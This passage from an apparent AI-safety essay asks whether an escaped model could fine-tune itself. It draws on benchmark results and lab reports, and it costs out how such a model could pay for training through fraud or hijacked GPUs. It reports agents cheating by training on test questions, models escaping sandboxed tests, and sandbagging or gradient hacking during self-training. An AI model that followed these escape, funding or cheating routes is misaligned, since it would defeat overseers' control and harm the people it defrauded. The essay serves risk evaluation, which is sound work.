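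Leike also doubted that the model could make itself smarter by fine-tuning, because it was unclear how to do this and the model would face "currently unsolved alignment problems". Developers can't yet be sure what goals a model will have after training, and an escaped model would have the same difficulty with its successor. If it trained a copy to be better at earning money, the copy might no longer pursue the original's goals. Leike thought the escaped model might settle for something less ambitious, such as crime to pay its cloud computing bills.

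His prediction that an escaped model would fall behind still looks right. A commenter in the 2026 LessWrong discussion *But have the weights left the server* also argued that rogue AIs can't improve themselves faster than the AIs in laboratories. Laboratories have also raised their spending on AI research agents. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of computation a day on coding agents, at customer prices, and that the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 each.

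However, premise 6 could be false even if the model falls behind the laboratories. The premise concerns whether the model will pass the danger threshold that applied when it was tested. A model that scored 30% against a threshold of 50% could train itself up to 55% while new models reached 90%. It would then be more dangerous than its test suggested.

Leike's doubt about how a model would fine-tune itself is less convincing than his point about goals, now that agents routinely fine-tune other models. In the experiment described earlier, a model that Anthropic trained on flawed environments became more inclined to break out and attack other systems, so training for skill can unintentionally change other behaviour. An escaped model could keep its old weights as a backup and test the new version first, but it would then have to judge another model's goals from its behaviour, which developers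 find very hard. Concern about changed goals would also restrain only a model that had lasting goals and cared about keeping them. A model that was carrying out an instruction to improve its score might fine-tune itself anyway.

Leike also noted that a model doesn't need research skills to escape, because it only has to install and debug existing software. A test of whether a model can escape therefore gives little information about whether it could improve itself afterwards. The two abilities are more closely linked when security is tighter, since only more capable models would get past it.

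### Agents that train other models

The best public evidence on whether agents can do the training comes from *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). Each agent had ten hours on one GPU, with internet access, to raise a small base model's score on a particular test as much as possible. A base model has had its initial training but not the later stages that make a useful assistant. The agent received no training code or data. There were four base models and seven tests, covering mathematics, science, coding, health advice, creative writing and function calling (giving correct commands to software tools).

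In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on a coding test. Its first attempt at training used 203,178 examples and ran out of time after almost six hours, with 38% of the training done. Claude then cut the dataset to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file that stopped the trained model from loading, and used its remaining time for a second round. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for using Claude, plus less than $30 for the GPU.

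Scores on the full benchmark have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 23.2% about five months later. By comparison, the untrained models scored 7.5%, and their developers' own trained versions scored 51.1%. *TrainExplorer* (2026) later reported 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Much of the early gain would be useless to a model training itself. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching base models to follow instructions and format their answers. Putting a few examples in the prompt raised the untrained models' average to 18.1%. A released model that has escaped can already format its answers, so it has to improve in other ways. The newest scores are above the range Rank and colleagues considered easy, but well below what the developers achieved.

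On narrow tasks, the agents sometimes did better than the developers. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The agent had ten GPU-hours, while developers typically use thousands. But Google was training a general assistant, and the agent only had to raise the score on one test. A replicating model could train itself or a successor just as narrowly, and might sacrifice unrelated abilities to get better at tasks such as managing servers.

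The agents also cheated. Rank and colleagues used another language model to check for forbidden methods, and it flagged 23 cases across five agents, mostly of training on the test questions. Opus 4.6, the best performer, accounted for 12 of these in 84 runs. In one run, Kimi K2.5 gave up on training and submitted a finished model it had downloaded. An escaped model that cheated like this when training itself would get a high score but no new skill, so cheating would hinder self-improvement. A model trying to improve itself rather than raise its score would have less reason to cheat.

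These experiments fall short of self-training in two ways. The agents worked on other models with no more than 4 billion parameters, which fit on one GPU, and those models had obvious room for improvement. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is closer to the case of training a finished model, and in that study a skilled human team barely improved the model's performance on hacking tasks.

### What the developers report about their own research

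Evidence from inside the companies covers larger models and more realistic research, but the companies produce it themselves.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a task that the company gives to each new Claude model. The model has to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. An escaped model with this skill could do more training on the same rented machine. But the speedup depends on how slow the original code was, and engineers have presumably already optimized a company's main training code far more.

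In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". By this measure, Claude's share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. The index therefore describes Claude's role inside a company that provides staff and computing power, and gives little evidence of what Claude could do without them.

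OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had met this goal by its own metrics. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total working time had been less than the humans'.

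OpenAI's figure for interventions is more useful for premise 6. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An escaped copy would have nobody to intervene. Some of those tasks might have succeeded anyway, since a researcher may intervene only to save time, but the figure is still a reason to doubt that the agents could do the same work alone. Very little of what the agents wrote went toward deciding what to work on, which an escaped model would have to do entirely by itself.

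### Better results from the same weights

The PostTrainBench results also show how much a model can gain from scaffolding alone. In each comparison below, the same model did the training with two different sets of tools.

| Agent's model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 7.7% with OpenCode | 19.7% with Codex |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0% with Codex | 26.9% with AutoTrainess |
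| GLM-5.2 | 31.7% with Claude Code | 39.0% with TrainExplorer |
| GLM-4.7 | 7.5% with OpenCode | 33.4% with ANDES |

OpenCode, Codex and Claude Code are general tools for running coding agents, while *AutoTrainess* (2026), ANDES and TrainExplorer are for training models. *AutoTrainess* gives the agent written instructions and tools for planning, preparing data, training and testing. ANDES helps the agent generate its own training examples. TrainExplorer has the agent choose methods from a library of more than 300 research papers, then change one part of the training at a time to see which changes help.

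The GLM-4.7 comparison shows the largest improvement, from achieving nothing to beating Claude Opus 4.8 with general tools, but it combines results from separate papers, so differences in set-up may explain some of the gap. The GLM-5.2 comparison is more reliable because it comes from a single paper. With TrainExplorer, GLM-5.2 also beat GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex.

People designed all of these tools, so the results do not show that a model could have invented them. But an escaped model might not need to invent them, because researchers publish their methods and often their code, and a model with internet access could download both. Testers can do the same before a replication test. This takes fewer resources than fine-tuning and covers an improvement that the model could make without changing its weights.

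### The condition of equal resources

Testers who fine-tune a model might hope that their result also covers self-training. If a model still fails after a skilled team has trained it, it seems unlikely to do better by training itself. The commenter who found "capable" too vague in Carlsmith's essay on sandbagging proposed a version of this as a clearer hypothesis, that an AI system given full autonomy could not do better at a task than people can get it to do with current techniques. They added the condition that the system has only about as many resources for fine-tuning as the people had.

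The condition is necessary because a model with more resources could make changes that the testers never tried. In the earlier worked example, testers who stopped at light fine-tuning would have missed the 60% that a model could reach by training itself, if it managed the costly run.

Equal spending may not be enough, since the model could be better than the testers at training models. The commenter expected AI systems to become better than people at drawing out other systems' abilities, and said that "current techniques" would then have to include those that use AI. Testers could address this by having the model, or an equally good one, help with the fine-tuning.

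The person who replied with the two definitions of "capable" suggested a budget of up to 1% of a model's initial training cost for getting it to do a task, and recognized that this would not cover a thousand separate abilities. By RAND's estimate of GPT-4's training cost, the budget would be $780,000. Dividing that equally among RepliBench's 20 task families would leave $39,000 for each.

### What an escaped copy could afford

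Whether the condition holds depends on how much money an escaped model could spend. Suppose a copy runs on one machine with eight GPUs. Rank and colleagues put the rental price of each GPU at $2.50 to $3 an hour, so at the higher price the copy costs $576 a day to run. Suppose it also earns $1,000 a day from freelance work or fraud, a figure I made up because nobody knows what a real agent could make. That leaves $424 a day for training.

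| Training run | Cost | Time for one copy to earn it | Time for 100 copies to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU for 10 hours, as in PostTrainBench | $30 | Under 2 hours | About a minute |
| 64 GPUs for one day | $4,608 | 11 days | Under 3 hours |
| Budget of the attacker in the gpt-oss study | $1 million | 6.5 years | 24 days |
| Initial training of GPT-4 | $78 million | About 500 years | 5 years |

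A single copy could afford light fine-tuning within days but would need years to match a well-funded attacker. It could not realistically train a successor from scratch. This fits Leike's expectation that an escaped model would not compete with the laboratories, but the model might still make smaller improvements that take it past a threshold.

The result depends heavily on how much the copy earns. At $600 a day, it would have only $24 a day left over and would need over six months to pay for the 64-GPU run. Below $576 a day, it could not pay for its own machine. A model that earns only enough to cover its cloud bills, as Leike imagined, would have no money left for training.

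The last column is based on each of 100 copies earning as much as a single copy would. But the copies might compete for the same freelance jobs, and a hundred copies committing fraud would attract more attention from banks and the police. If earnings did grow with the number of copies, then in less than a month the group could afford to match $1 million spent by testers. Kinniment and colleagues warned in 2023 that it might become much harder to estimate an upper limit on a system's abilities once it could replicate, because thousands or millions of copies could run for years, fine-tune themselves and possibly train more advanced successors.

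Stealing computing power would be faster than earning the money for it. At $3 an hour, $1 million buys about 333,000 GPU-hours, which 1,000 hijacked GPUs could supply in two weeks. But the owners would probably notice their machines running at full load. Air and colleagues thought finding suitable machines to break into was the main obstacle for current open-weight models. Machines scattered across the internet also exchange data too slowly for many kinds of training. They would be more useful for reinforcement learning, where each machine can make its own attempts at a task and send back only the results.

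A model that can't earn money, rent machines or break into them has no computing power to train with unless somebody provides it, which limits how far it could improve itself. Testers could therefore use the model's scores on acquiring money and computing power to estimate how much training it could do, then use at least that much when they fine-tune it on the remaining steps.

### Giving the model training tools inside the test

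Testers could also do no fine-tuning themselves and let the model try to fine-tune itself. They would first score the original model on a replication test. They would then give it a copy of its own weights, some GPUs, public training data and a fixed budget, all on a sealed network, and run the test again on whatever it produced, including any notes and scaffolding.

Kinniment and colleagues counted improving itself among the abilities a replicating system needs. Their LLaMA task was a small step toward testing this, but none of their agents completed the task. The agents in PostTrainBench now do comparable work on small models, so the full version of the test would be much more informative today.

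Letting the model train itself has a clear advantage over ordinary fine-tuning when the model is the only actor. Training on the testers' demonstrations may teach it something it would never have worked out, whereas any skill it gains by training itself is one it could acquire alone, at least with the resources in the test. Testers could also compare the two results to check their fine-tuning. If the original model scored 30%, the version they trained scored 45%, and the version that trained itself on the same budget scored 52%, they would know that their fine-tuning had not reached the highest score the model could get.

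But a model that was holding back in the original test could also decline to improve itself. A poor result would be weak evidence that the model lacked the ability unless the testers had other evidence that the model was trying, so this method does not replace the supervised fine-tuning that can expose sandbagging.

It could even interfere with that fine-tuning, because the test creates the conditions in which Hubinger thinks gradient hacking might be quite easy. The model can edit its own weights, and it could use a folder of notes as the database for recording its commitments. Testers should therefore run their supervised fine-tuning on a clean copy that the model could never edit, and throw away the weights and notes from the self-training test afterwards.

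The test would also be much shorter than the months or years an escaped copy might have. Testers could try several time limits and see whether the score was still rising at the longest. When Rank and colleagues varied the time limit, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten. They abandoned 20-hour runs because agents often stopped before the tenth hour. A plateau may reflect a lack of persistence that better scaffolding would fix, so it is only weak evidence that more time would not help.

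The greatest drawback of this test is its danger. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got out of supposedly isolated tests in 2026, but none of them is known to have had access to its own weights. A model that got out of this test might be able to take its weights with it. A developer could reduce the risk by giving the model a smaller model's weights to improve instead of its own. That would measure its skill as a trainer, but the developer would still have to estimate how much a larger, already well-trained model could improve.
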